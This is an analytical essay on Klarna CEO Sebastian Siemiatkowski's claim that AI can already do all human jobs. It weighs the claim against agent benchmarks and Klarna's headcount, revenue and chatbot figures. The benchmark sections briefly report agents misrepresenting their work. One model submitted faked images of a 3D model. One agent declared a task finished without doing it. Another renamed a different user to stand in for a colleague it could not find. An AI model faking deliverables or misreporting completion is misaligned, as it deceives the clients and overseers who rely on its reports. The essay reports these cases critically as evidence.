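# Sebastian Siemiatkowski's claim that AI can already do all human jobs

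## What Siemiatkowski said, and what "can already" means

Sebastian Siemiatkowski co-founded Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and is its chief executive. Klarna began about twenty years ago with interest-free "buy now, pay later" loans to online shoppers, as Liz Hoffman recounts in Semafor's *Klarna on the fight for ‘top of wallet’*, and has since become a bank in Europe and a competitor to credit cards. In December 2024, when Siemiatkowski said that AI could already do every human job, Klarna had 85 million customers and had just filed confidentially for a US stock market listing. Analysts valued it at about $14.6 billion, according to the Bloomberg story that ran as Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024). That was well above its value of $6.7 billion in 2022 but far below the $45.6 billion of 2021. Klarna had close ties to OpenAI, the maker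 of ChatGPT, whose technology powers Klarna's customer service chatbot. Siemiatkowski wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", as Kantrowitz recalls in *Klarna CEO* (2025).

### The interview and the avatar

Siemiatkowski made the claim in an interview with Bloomberg Television in New York on 12 December 2024. He offered it as an opinion: "AI can already do all of the jobs that we, as humans, do." He then said, "It's just a question about how we apply it and use it." Bloomberg's written story, as Fortune carried it that day, opened with Klarna's year-old hiring freeze and did not include the first sentence, which later became famous. *Klarna’s CEO warns AI is already capable of doing any human job* (Burleigh, 2025) includes the second sentence, but people who repeated the claim often left it out. Kantrowitz did, and so did the New York Times, in a passage that the economist Joshua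 Gans reproduces in *do we want a faster human*.

Klarna had recently staged a demonstration of the same idea by having an AI-generated version of Siemiatkowski present its third-quarter results in his place. He told Bloomberg that the jobs people like least are those of lawyers, chief executives and bankers, and that he was two of the three. "Let's replace our jobs first," he recalled saying. His purpose, in Bloomberg's paraphrase, was to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs. Bloomberg's coverage of what he said that December contains both "ultimately" and "already", though "ultimately" makes a much weaker claim.

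The avatar is weak evidence that AI can "already" do all human jobs. It announced results in public, which is a single task (one piece of work with a definite result), while Siemiatkowski kept the rest of the job.

### Three readings

The claim could be false, bold or close to trivial, depending on what "can already" means. The weakest reading is capability in principle, where AI has the basic abilities a job needs but nobody has yet built a system that does the job. A stronger reading is demonstrated capability, where an existing AI system has done the work to an acceptable standard in a test. The strongest is deployed use, where an AI system routinely does the work inside a real organisation.

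Klarna's own chatbot illustrates the difference between them. When Klarna first launched it, Kantrowitz reports, the bot could not tell customers why the company had turned them down for certain services. By May 2025 it could. Someone who said at the launch that AI could already answer that question would arguably have been right in principle, since explaining a recorded decision in plain language is the kind of thing language models do, but a customer who asked the chatbot would still have got no answer.

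In January 2025 Siemiatkowski explained in a long post on X which of these he meant, though he did not use these terms. The post is dated 6 January, but American reporters placed it on Sunday the 5th, probably because of the time difference. *Klarna CEO says he feels 'gloomy' because AI is developing so quickly* (Lake, 2025) quotes his argument that the major breakthrough in AI is a computer that can reason, and that this has "basically been achieved already". *The CEO of a large company claims*, on the German site Mein-MMO, paraphrases his next step, that machines now handle simple logical tasks almost without error and that advanced reasoning is only a combination of such tasks. He described human work as "simply reasoning combined with knowledge/experience" and concluded that AI "is capable of doing all our jobs, my own included".

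The word "already" rests on a comparison with the human brain. *‘Not Necessarily Super Excited About This’* (Shibu, 2025) reports Siemiatkowski's argument that brains were capable of creating cars, computers and rockets hundreds of years ago, but people needed centuries of research and innovation before they could build any of them. (Mein-MMO puts the starting point at 1700.) In his view, AI today likewise has the raw ability, but he conceded that how to combine reasoning and knowledge to replicate present-day work is "not yet entirely solved". He wrote "who knows for sure?" about how long the solution would take, and ruled out only hundreds of years (Tangermann, *CEO Who Bragged About Replacing Workers With AI Now Distressed*).

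The post defends only the claim that AI can do all jobs in principle, which is weaker than what Siemiatkowski said in the interview. There, the only open question was how "we apply it and use it", which suggests that the technology is finished and companies have been slow to adopt it. According to the post, the system that could do everyone's job does not exist yet, and somebody still has to do the research to produce it.

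The brain comparison gives "capable" a coherent meaning, but it gives no reason to think that AI is capable in that sense. A person born in 1700 had much the same brain as a rocket engineer and lacked only the knowledge, tools and materials. We can say this with confidence only because rockets now exist. Anyone who said in 1700 that human brains could build one would have been guessing, even if correctly.

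A further difficulty is that the brain hardly changed between 1700 and the first rockets, while everything around it did, whereas AI developers keep replacing the models themselves. If AI one day performs every job using models far better than those of December 2024, it would not follow that the AI of December 2024 could have done so. For "already" to hold even in principle, the building blocks have to be finished and only the assembly missing. Siemiatkowski accepts this, since he writes that the most critical breakthrough, reasoning, "is behind us", and his claim depends heavily on whether it is.

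If this is true, people can conclude little from it about their own jobs. A coachman in 1700 who learned that human brains were capable of building cars would not have known whether to retrain.

### What most listeners heard

Few people took the interview in this modest sense. Burleigh's article appeared four weeks after the post, under a headline that described AI as "already capable of doing any human job" and Klarna as "already living it". The second half is about deployed use. Mein-MMO also conflated capability with deployed use, reporting that Klarna had stopped hiring because AI could already take over all tasks. Shibu came closer to the post, writing that AI is "currently capable of replacing jobs" but that getting there will take further research. Those two claims seem contradictory unless "capable" means capable in principle.

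The critics mostly answered the stronger claim too. The New York Times, in the passage Gans reproduces, called it "a view that goes far beyond what most experts claim". Akash Nigam, who runs the AI avatar company Genies, told Lake that the idea of AI performing every human job was "more speculative than realistic at this point", because a chief executive needs emotional intelligence, adaptability and nuanced leadership, which AI could not fully replicate yet. Siemiatkowski could accept all of that without changing his post, because "yet" and "at this point" are about existing systems. Tangermann's objection is more fundamental. It dismissed the takeover of almost any serious job as far-fetched, arguing partly that the technology of the day still struggled with basic reasoning tasks. If that was right, the breakthrough had not happened by January 2025, and the claim failed even in principle.

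It would be unfair to blame the listeners.

 

Siemiatkowski said "already" in an interview about Klarna, which had stopped hiring and had recently used an avatar to announce its results. At the time, Klarna was crediting its chatbot with the work of 700 full-time agents. He gave his explanation about brains and rockets more than three weeks later. Reddit users cited by Mein-MMO thought he was praising AI to distract from Klarna's finances, and one pointed to an investor that Klarna shares with OpenAI. Klarna was preparing to list its shares, which gave it a reason to look like a leader in AI. That may help explain his strong wording, but it doesn't show whether AI can do the jobs.

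### The qualifications, in order

Siemiatkowski first qualified the claim when he told Yahoo Finance, "There are specific jobs that are very clearly not going to be replaced," before adding that he did not "see the end of this". RetailWire's *Klarna Froze Hiring Nearly a Year Ago Thanks to AI* (2024) quoted the remark on 13 December 2024, so he made it no later than the day after the Bloomberg interview, too early for it to be a retreat under criticism. He names none of these jobs in the words RetailWire quotes. The remark doesn't strictly contradict the claim, because a job can survive even though AI is able to do it, for instance where customers insist on a person. It does contradict the conclusion many drew from the interview, that every job will go, but it doesn't address when jobs will be replaced.

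By February 2025, Siemiatkowski's claim had a large exception for physical work. In remarks that Burleigh reports, he predicted that desk workers were the most exposed and that jobs such as driving a truck were safer, because proper robots would take a little more time to develop. He presented this as a matter of timing. That is correct if the claim is about capability in principle and "AI" includes machines nobody has built yet. On either of the stronger readings, the exception narrows the claim from "all of the jobs" to desk jobs.

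Siemiatkowski's concession in May 2025 was only about timing. Klarna had announced that it would hire human customer service agents again, and a week of headlines had declared its automation drive a failure. Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that the headlines were wrong and that the amount of work AI did at Klarna "will continue to go up". But he also compared himself to Elon Musk, as someone who says "everything's gonna happen in three months, when it probably will take three years". He was joking about a habit while discussing Klarna's own programme, so it would be a mistake to treat the three years as a forecast for all human work. The admission is consistent with the in-principle reading. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was doing, or had been shown to do, everyone's job in December 2024, because something three years away has not happened yet.

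A month later he told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2025), in *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first future*, that replacing a chief executive is "definitely easier" than replacing a nurse. This only ranks the two jobs, and AI could still replace the nurse some years after the executive. He had let his avatar present Klarna's results again, but did not fear that it would replace him any time soon. In the same interview, he said that AI can pretend to be empathetic but that "at the core, people crave human connection". He expected a real person on the line to become "a VIP thing" for which customers might pay extra. If that is also what makes the nurse hard to replace, further research won't remove the obstacle, because a better model is still not a person.

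In October 2025 he gave a narrower version, again on Bloomberg Television, using the 8,000 translators who work in Brussels as his example. He said AI can largely do their jobs, with some humans to check the quality, as PYMNTS reports in *Klarna CEO Says AI Will Drive ‘Massive Shift’ in Employment*. His statement the year before included neither "largely" nor "some humans". The new version is easier to test because it concerns a named occupation and specifies the work left for people. It is also a different claim, because employers would still need some translators.

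The clearest exception dates from February 2026, when Siemiatkowski appeared on the podcast *20VC*. He described Klarna staff who talk to Nike in Portland, Shein in China and the payments company Adyen in Amsterdam, and said it would be "vital to offer a human connection there". Munis (2026), in *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, takes this to mean that AI could never replace the people who work directly with retailers. "Never" is stronger than the words Munis quotes, but Siemiatkowski attached no date to the exception, and he made it while predicting that the rest of the company would keep shrinking. This exception therefore changes what he is claiming, not only when it comes true. If Nike wants to deal with a human being at Klarna, an AI system cannot meet that need, however well it reasons.

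The exception also covers more of Klarna's work than he seems to have noticed. In 2020, when Klarna was trying to catch up with a rival in the United States, Siemiatkowski made 1,000 sales calls to American retail executives himself, and by the end of that year the company had deals with roughly half of the country's 100 largest chains. He told Edgecliffe-Johnson that the experience taught him and his team that "nothing beats the CEO sales pitch". Talking to retailers was part of his own job, which in January 2025 he had listed among the jobs that AI was capable of doing.

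## Is a job only reasoning plus knowledge?

Siemiatkowski's exception for the staff who deal with Nike and Shein sits badly with his post of January 2025, because the argument there treats every job as the same kind of thing. In the wording that Lake quotes, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human work is "simply reasoning combined with knowledge/experience".
2. The most critical breakthrough, reasoning, "is behind us".
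3. So AI is capable of doing every job.

Even if work is only reasoning plus knowledge, Siemiatkowski's conclusion doesn't quite follow, because an AI system that can reason also needs the knowledge. He seems to have assumed that AI already has it. Lake reports that he pointed to AI's vast knowledge base, but a good employee also knows unpublished things, such as which manager will approve an unusual refund and why the company dropped its last supplier. An employer could write these down and give them to the AI, so this problem doesn't defeat his argument, but someone does have to do that work.

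Premise 1 fails for physical work. A nurse who turns a patient in bed needs reasoning and knowledge, but also has to physically move the patient. Siemiatkowski more or less admits this when he ranks nurses as harder to replace than chief executives. His definition was plausible only for desk work, so it is fair to test it there.

Premise 2 was open to dispute when Siemiatkowski wrote it. Even so, Gans, who thinks Siemiatkowski's plans for Klarna are a "pipe dream", opens his reply by crediting OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-pro with "a major productivity shock" to his own research. By November 2026 there was much less room to dispute the premise. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest models solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting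 it so that a computer can check every step.

Models that appeared almost two years after the claim allow a test of premise 1 that nobody could run in December 2024, though they can't show that premise 2 was true then. If desk work is only reasoning plus knowledge, a model that reasons this well should be able to do nearly all of it.

### Tasks and jobs

A job is a set of tasks that one person does, together with the coordination and responsibility that connect them. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, objected to Siemiatkowski's claim because AI could do many of the separate tasks in an office job but struggled to combine them. He thought this could change within a few years, so he and Siemiatkowski disagree more about what AI can do now than about where it is going.

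Customer service shows what the combining involves. Answering a refund query is a task, but a good worker also notices that the last five complaints were about the same shop, tells whoever handles that shop, and checks a week later that they acted on it. Nobody assigns workers to notice such patterns, and a test made up of refund queries wouldn't measure whether they do.

Brynjolfsson had already measured the effect of AI in this job. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), he, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, so the economists could compare workers who had it with workers who were still waiting. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. It read the customer's messages and suggested replies, which the worker could send, edit or ignore.

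Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers improved by about 30%, while the best workers became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. This is probably because the assistant had learned the best workers' habits from their chats and passed them on to newcomers. The result gives Siemiatkowski some support, since it suggests that AI can learn at least part of what he calls "experience".

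The study doesn't show whether AI could replace these workers, because a person handled every chat. The assistant might have dealt with most customers alone, with the workers only slowing it down, or it might have served them badly without someone to reject its bad suggestions. A gain of 15% is consistent with either possibility. To tell which is right, the economists would have needed a group of customers who dealt only with the AI.

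### A faster human

Gans argues that generative AI does "human stuff", only faster and more cheaply, because it learns from things people have written and made. But people at work rarely know what to do without direction from a boss or the market. AI agents (language models that use software tools to carry out work in several steps) inherit this need, so they require monitoring, guidance and management, and more of it as their numbers grow. Gans makes an exception for AI that learns to predict outcomes directly instead of imitating human judgement. In radiology, he writes, such systems can do better without human involvement.

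This is a good argument that somebody must manage the AI, but a weaker one that the manager must be human. Most managers today are people managing people, and if generative AI really is a faster human, it should make a faster manager too. Gans is more convincing about the top of the chain, since an owner or customer has to want something before a person or machine can usefully do it, but that may keep very few people in work.

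Siemiatkowski's best reply to both economists is his follow-up to the claim, quoted in AIM Research's *Klarna Slashes Jobs, Boosts Pay, and Replaces CEO with AI*, that what remains is a question of how "we apply it and use it". Combining tasks and managing AI agents both take reasoning and knowledge of the company. If AI did both badly in early 2025, he could say that companies had not yet set it up properly. Klarna's experience supports this argument. Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* credits the success of the company's chatbot partly to clear instructions and good documentation, "essentially treating it as a new employee that needs thorough onboarding". Human recruits also need onboarding, and that does not mean they are incapable of the job.

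The reply works if Siemiatkowski means that AI could do every job in principle, but it concedes that AI isn't doing the jobs that need a better set-up. It also makes the claim hard to refute, since he can blame any failure on the set-up. To test it, we can check whether AI got better at whole pieces of work because companies arranged the same models more cleverly or because developers built better models.

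### Twenty steps

Even if machines handle simple logical tasks almost without error, as assumed in the post, the chance of an error grows quickly when a job chains many of these tasks together. A worker who gets each step right 95% of the time has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of finishing a 20-step job without error.

This assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Real errors often cluster. An AI agent that misreads its instructions may get most of the steps wrong, while one that reads them correctly may get nearly all of them right. Clustering raises the share of perfect runs, up to 95% if every run is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

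Checking each step changes the result even more. Suppose a checker catches a share *c* of the errors, never rejects good work, and sends each caught error back for one more try. If the second try also succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of getting a step right rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × *c* × 0.95.

| How the worker proceeds | Chance that one step is right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
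| No checking | 95% | 36% |
| Checker catches half the errors, one retry | 97.4% | 59% |
| Checker catches every error, one retry | 99.75% | 95% |
| No checking, but a better worker | 99% | 82% |

A person with the same error rate would do no better without checks, which is one reason offices have reviewers. So the 36% doesn't prove that AI can't do a long job. To do one, an AI system would need to notice its own mistakes and have a fair chance of avoiding them on the second try. If an agent fails at a step because it can't use the software, a retry will fail too, so the odds won't improve.

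### What AI agents could finish in December 2024

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), published in the month of Siemiatkowski's interview, tested AI agents on office work. The agents worked in a simulated software company with its own code store, shared documents, project tracker and chat system. The 175 tasks covered areas such as software engineering, project management, finance and administration. Agents could message simulated colleagues, each with a name and a role, played by another language model. Every task had several checkpoints, and an agent completed the task only if it passed all of them.

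The best agent in December 2024 completed 24% of the tasks. In a later version of the paper, the best score is 30.3%, from Google's newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents did better at software engineering than at data science, administration and finance, where many models completed no tasks. Xu and colleagues suspect that developers had concentrated on coding, and that models have little administrative and financial data to learn from because companies keep those records private. If so, the agents failed partly because they lacked the knowledge in premise 1.

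Some of the failures fit Siemiatkowski's reply. One agent got stuck because it couldn't close a welcome pop-up, while another, which looked at the page as an image instead of reading it as text, had less trouble. Better software around the model could fix that. Others look like failures of reasoning, which are hard to blame on poor onboarding. An agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, got a name, and declared the task finished without writing to that person. Another couldn't find the person it needed in the chat system, so it gave a different user that person's name.

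Xu and colleagues caution against concluding from their results that any whole job is at risk, because they didn't cover all the tasks in any occupation. It is much safer to infer that an agent that fails three quarters of a set of clearly described tasks can't do the jobs those tasks come from. They didn't measure how people would score, but they confirmed that each task could be completed in full. Their result is strong evidence against Siemiatkowski's claim if it is about what AI has been shown to do, even for desk jobs. It doesn't settle whether AI could do these jobs in principle, though the agent's failure to write to its new colleague is some evidence against premise 2.

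### What they can finish now

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on work that clients bought, rather than on simulated tasks. The benchmark contains 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis, most of them from workers on the platform Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product.

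Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work fulfils the brief at least as well and "would be accepted by a reasonable client as the commissioned work". The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring sheets, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards.

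In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. A July 2026 update, which the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes in *AI打工大排行* (2026), put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These scores also measure demonstrated capability. In October 2025, ten months after Siemiatkowski said AI could already do all human jobs, the best agent failed 39 projects out of 40. That figure is now badly out of date, because the best model can do about two in five. His claim is still false on this test, and the test is easier than a job. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and any project that required dealing with people, and every brief is complete, so the agent never has to find out what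 the client wants.

The July results also offer evidence on whether AI only needed companies to apply it well. Fable 5 worked with a second agent that played a demanding client. This agent opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out. It did the job of the checker in the 20-step example, and the Center for AI Safety, which runs the benchmark with Scale AI, believes it turned extra spending into better work. That supports Siemiatkowski. It also counts against Gans, because one AI supervised another.

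But the set-up doesn't explain all the progress, much of which probably came from better models that did not exist in December 2024. All three new models ran with stronger supporting software than earlier ones, and their scores still differed widely, though Fable 5 also had a larger budget (up to $150 a project, against $50). AI also still evaluates this kind of work poorly. 新智元 reports that when the center tried replacing its human evaluators with an automated one, the automated evaluator overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D model could tell.

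The agents also did not fail more often on projects that had taken people longer, as they would have if each project were a chain of equally risky steps. Whether an agent succeeds seems to depend more on the kind of work than on its length. This is a difficulty for premise 1. Fable 5.2 is one of a pair of models that can formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, yet it fails to satisfy a reasonable client on most projects in a collection where the typical price was $200. Its failures are hardly due to a lack of reasoning in the ordinary sense. In July the center showed three examples of Fable 5's work, and none met a professional standard. One was a ring that was clearly better than earlier models' attempts but had crudely made prongs around the stone.

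Siemiatkowski could say that a jeweller's eye is part of "knowledge/experience". Premise 1 would then hold, but only because "experience" would cover anything a worker might need, and we could no longer infer from a breakthrough in reasoning that AI has that experience.

OpenAI's researchers give AI agents real work every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the estimate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. If errors simply compounded with length, a 46% success rate would fall to about 21% when the task doubled in length, so the estimated 35% suggests that these agents handle longer work better than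 that calculation predicts.

The agents' success rates varied widely by task, with 79% at watching training runs for problems and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could explain part of the rise since March, though some of it surely reflects greater ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for the evaluation group METR and found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

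These are still tasks, and a researcher chose each one. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what needs doing while several agents take on limited pieces of it. Gear Live (2026) reports that in September a person had to step in at least once in most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. Gans would recognise this as management. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI itself as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

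OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, and EconoTimes reports that the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that agents that can't do a researcher's whole job may still be worth more to a team than many of its members.

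## What Klarna's shrinking workforce shows

Klarna has lost half of its employees since the end of 2022 while its business has grown, and Siemiatkowski offers this as proof that AI can do people's jobs. Unlike the OpenAI researchers' answers to a hypothetical question about headcount, this is evidence about AI in actual use, because Klarna has customers to serve. One payments company can't prove anything about all human work, but it could show that AI has taken over a large share of one firm's office jobs. To tell whether it has, we need to know whether AI did the work of the people who left.

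### The headcount figures

Published figures for the fall in Klarna's headcount start from different dates. In December 2024 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that headcount had fallen 22% in a year to 3,500, according to Fortune, which puts the earlier headcount at about 4,500. Kantrowitz reports his claim that AI had helped cut the workforce by 40%, from 5,527 in December 2022 to 3,422 in December 2024, though that is a fall of 38%. The drop is larger still when measured from about 7,000 people in 2022 to fewer than 3,000 in early 2026.

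These figures are compatible. In the filing for its share listing, Klarna reported 4,352 full-time employees at the end of 2023, according to Banking Dive, which is close to the rounded 4,500. The 7,000 figure dates from before the 2022 layoffs. It probably also includes people whom the company's accounts leave out, since Klarna's *Interim report* (2026) gives an average of only 6,075 full-time equivalents for the first half of 2022 (two half-time workers count as one).

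The latest figure, from the same report, is an average of 2,588 for the first half of 2026. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* lists 2,795 employees and 354 consultants at the end of 2025. The company had 419 consultants a year earlier, so it wasn't simply replacing employees with consultants.

### Layoffs, attrition and the hiring freeze

In May 2022 Klarna laid off about a tenth of its staff, and Siemiatkowski has since admitted that it had hired too many people. He told Sequoia Capital that he first tried ChatGPT that November. Any comparison that starts from 7,000 employees therefore includes roughly 1,500 departures, almost all of which happened before Klarna could have replaced anyone with a chatbot.

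Since then Klarna has shrunk mostly by natural attrition, which means that people leave and the company doesn't replace them. About 20% of its staff leave each year. A company with 4,500 employees that loses 20% and hires nobody ends the year with 3,600, so a hiring freeze alone explains about 900 of the 1,000 jobs that went in the year to December 2024. The same calculation works over three years:

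| End of year | Klarna's employees | If 20% had left each year and nobody had joined |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,527 | 5,527 |
| 2023 | 4,352 | 4,422 |
| 2024 | 3,422 | 3,537 |
| 2025 | 2,795 | 2,830 |

Siemiatkowski's claim that Klarna had stopped hiring was exaggerated, but not by much. Two days after the Bloomberg interview, TechCrunch found more than 50 open positions at the company, which had also recently filled jobs in policy, software engineering and partnerships. Klarna replied that it still hired for essential roles, mainly in engineering, according to the summary in Best of AI's *Klarna's CEO says it stopped hiring thanks to AI* (2024). In 2025, 740 employees (22%) left. Judging by the change in headcount, between 110 and 170 people probably joined, so Klarna replaced fewer than one in four of those who left.

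A hiring freeze is compatible with Siemiatkowski's explanation that AI was doing the work, but Klarna may also have left those jobs empty because it never needed them. The timing gives some support to the second possibility. The workforce shrank by 21% in 2023, before the chatbot launched and mostly before the freeze that Siemiatkowski described to Bloomberg. Some staff were already experimenting with ChatGPT that year, but those experiments are unlikely to have replaced a fifth of the company.

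Siemiatkowski also said in December 2024 that about 200 people at Klarna were using AI for their core work. If AI had replaced the 1,000 people who left that year by making their colleagues more productive, each of those 200 would have had to cover for five people who left. AI could have done some of the work without the 200 employees' help, but going by Siemiatkowski's number, Klarna doesn't seem to have been running on AI already.

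People also leave companies for reasons unrelated to AI. FXC Intelligence's *Klarna on track to halve its workforce with AI* notes that Klarna's average rating on Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers, fell from 3.8 in 2022 to 3.0 in 2024. Unhappy employees are more likely to quit, so a hiring freeze shrinks their company's workforce faster, regardless of what AI can do.

The hiring freeze has changed who works at Klarna. In 2025 the number of employees aged 30 or under fell by 39%, from 775 to 474, while the number over 30 fell by 12%. Some of the younger employees turned 31, but a company that hires few people also takes on few beginners. If AI has reduced the number of jobs on Klarna's own staff, many of the people affected are probably ones the company never hired, and layoff counts would not include them.

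### Did the work still get done?

If Klarna had lost half its staff and its business had shrunk as well, there would be little to explain. Its business has grown instead. Payment Expert's *Klarna posts record sales but slips back into loss* (2025) reports the company's claim that revenue per employee had tripled since 2022. A few months later Klarna put the figure at $1.24 million, 3.6 times the 2022 level. The half-year accounts allow a similar calculation, using net operating income, which is roughly revenue after interest and commission costs:

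| January to June | Average full-time equivalents | Net operating income (SEK billion) | Income per full-time equivalent (SEK million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6,075 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 5,217 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 2024 | 3,973 | 11.2 | 2.8 |
| 2025 | 3,248 | 12.3 | 3.8 |
| 2026 | 2,588 | 15.2 | 5.9 |

Income per employee rose almost fivefold in four years, but about half of that increase came from having fewer employees. Even if income had stayed at its 2022 level, the ratio would have risen 2.3-fold. The same would happen at a company that dismissed people who had nothing to do.

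Revenue can also rise without anyone getting more done. Interest rates climbed steeply from 2022, so a lender could earn more on the same loan. Rates were falling by 2025, but Klarna was making more of its longer instalment loans. Its interest income grew by 29% that year, while its commission income, mostly fees from shops, grew by 8%.

Counting customers avoids this problem. Klarna had 93 million active customers and 675,000 shops at the end of 2024. A year later it had 118 million customers and 966,000 shops, with 18% fewer employees. Earlier overstaffing can't easily explain all of the reduction. TechCrunch noted in December 2024 that Klarna's workforce was back to roughly its 2021 size, and the company has since lost about another quarter of its staff while continuing to grow.

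However, Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) credits the new shops to payment processors such as Stripe and Nexi, which now switch Klarna on automatically for the shops they serve. The number of shops rose by 54% in a year. One agreement with a processor can bring in thousands of shops, which makes each employee look more productive even if no AI is involved.

Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, Klarna's headcount fell by 49% but its operating expenses fell by 8%. Some of the savings went to the people who stayed, because Siemiatkowski had promised them faster pay rises in return for using AI. In the second quarter of 2026, adjusted operating expenses were $355 million, 24% more than a year earlier, although the average number of staff had fallen by a fifth over the first half. Klarna says it was spending more on marketing, including around the World Cup. It made a profit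 of $9 million that quarter and then a loss in the next, on revenue of $1.01 billion, as wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026) reports.

Klarna runs a much bigger business with half the people, and AI is probably part of the reason. Its accounts don't show how large a part. To measure that, we would need a comparison group like the one Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had, such as a similar payments company that stopped hiring at the same time but didn't use AI.

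### The chatbot's 853 workers

Klarna's customer service chatbot is better evidence, because we know which work it does. It grew out of a tool for settling disputes, such as when a customer says a parcel never came and the shop says it did. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that a team had this tool working within two months. About two months later, the team had cleared a backlog that Klarna had always had and asked for more disputes. The team then moved on to using AI to answer customers directly. Because of a bug, a few thousand customers didn't know they were talking to AI, and reading those conversations helped convince Klarna that the chatbot was good enough.

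Klarna measures its chatbot's output by the number of full-time customer service workers who would handle the same volume. That number was 700 in early 2024, 800 in May 2025 and 853 in November 2025. That November, Siemiatkowski said the chatbot had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025).

The figure of 800 workers is plausible only if each person handles about two chats at once, which Siemiatkowski says is not uncommon. In May 2025 the chatbot was handling 1.3 million queries a month, or 1,625 per worker. Human agents took 11 minutes per chat on average, so handling 1,625 chats one at a time would take about 300 hours, nearly twice a full-time month. The figure may still be too high, because the chatbot gets many of the easy questions, such as whether a payment went through, and people would answer those faster than average.

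These workers were employed by outside contractors, so the chatbot's taking over their work doesn't account for the fall in Klarna's own headcount from 5,527 to 2,795. Siemiatkowski said in 2024 that, as far as he knew, nobody had lost their job because of the chatbot, since the contractors had plenty of other clients. Klarna expected to save about $40 million a year, or $57,000 for each of the original 700 agent-equivalents.

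Klarna had also automated simple queries later than other firms, so some of its sudden gain came from catching up. Siemiatkowski admitted that some of Klarna's instructions to its human agents had been poor, and that writing better ones for the AI had improved the service from both the humans and the AI.

According to Klarna, the chatbot matched human agents on customer satisfaction, led to 25% fewer repeat queries and finished a chat in two minutes. These are good results, but the comparison is uneven. Human agents get the harder questions, as well as the customers who type "agent" as soon as a chat begins because other companies' bots have annoyed them.

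In the same 2024 interview, someone asked Siemiatkowski whether AI would replace the whole customer service department. He answered that "there's no chance that the human agents are going away anytime soon". He said that some customers would always prefer a person and that the AI didn't resolve many complex queries well. The second reason seriously weakens what he told Bloomberg that December, because customer service was the job that Klarna had automated most visibly, and by his own account AI could not yet do all of it.

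### Hiring people again

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna would recruit human agents, saying that the company had put too much weight on cost and had ended up with "lower quality". Klarna objected to the headlines that followed. Siemiatkowski could have been referring to a bad bot or to cheap outsourced workers, and Kantrowitz reports that the new recruits were to handle harder conversations that Klarna had previously outsourced.

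Siemiatkowski replied that AI was doing more of the work than before and was starting to take over "level-two support", the more difficult queries that front-line workers pass on. The rise from 700 to 800 agent-equivalents fits this. But the chatbot handled two thirds of Klarna's chats both in its first month and in May 2025. Its share of the work could have grown only if it was getting harder chats, and the only evidence for that is Klarna's own account.

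So the headlines were wrong to describe a retreat, but the recruitment does count against the claim that AI could already do every job. Klarna had as strong a reason as any company to let AI handle the difficult conversations, and it chose to pay people to do it. Klarna (2026) also reported that customer service and operations cost $58 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 14% from $51 million a year earlier. The amount customers spent through Klarna grew slightly faster, by 18%.

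### Why Siemiatkowski talks about it

In the February 2025 New York Times article *Why Is This C.E.O. Bragging About Replacing Humans With A.I.?*, Noam Scheiber argued that Klarna's story about AI replacing workers was useful for its upcoming share listing. When Klarna listed in September 2025 at $40 a share, existing shareholders sold 29.3 million shares, worth almost $1.2 billion.

Siemiatkowski has given two motives, a duty to warn people about what is coming and "self-promotion, for sure". The duty to warn is more than a later excuse, since he had already told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that Klarna published the figure of 700 partly because politicians were too slow to think about how AI would affect society.

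Neither motive makes his claims true or false. But with a listing ahead, he had good reason to credit AI for the shrinking workforce whether it was the main cause or a minor one, so his explanation is weak evidence of how much AI contributed.

Klarna was more careful in its listing documents, where a misleading statement can have legal consequences. It attributed the fall to a "strategic decision to reduce our overall headcount" and to become more efficient by using AI. That explanation does not establish how many of the jobs AI had taken over.

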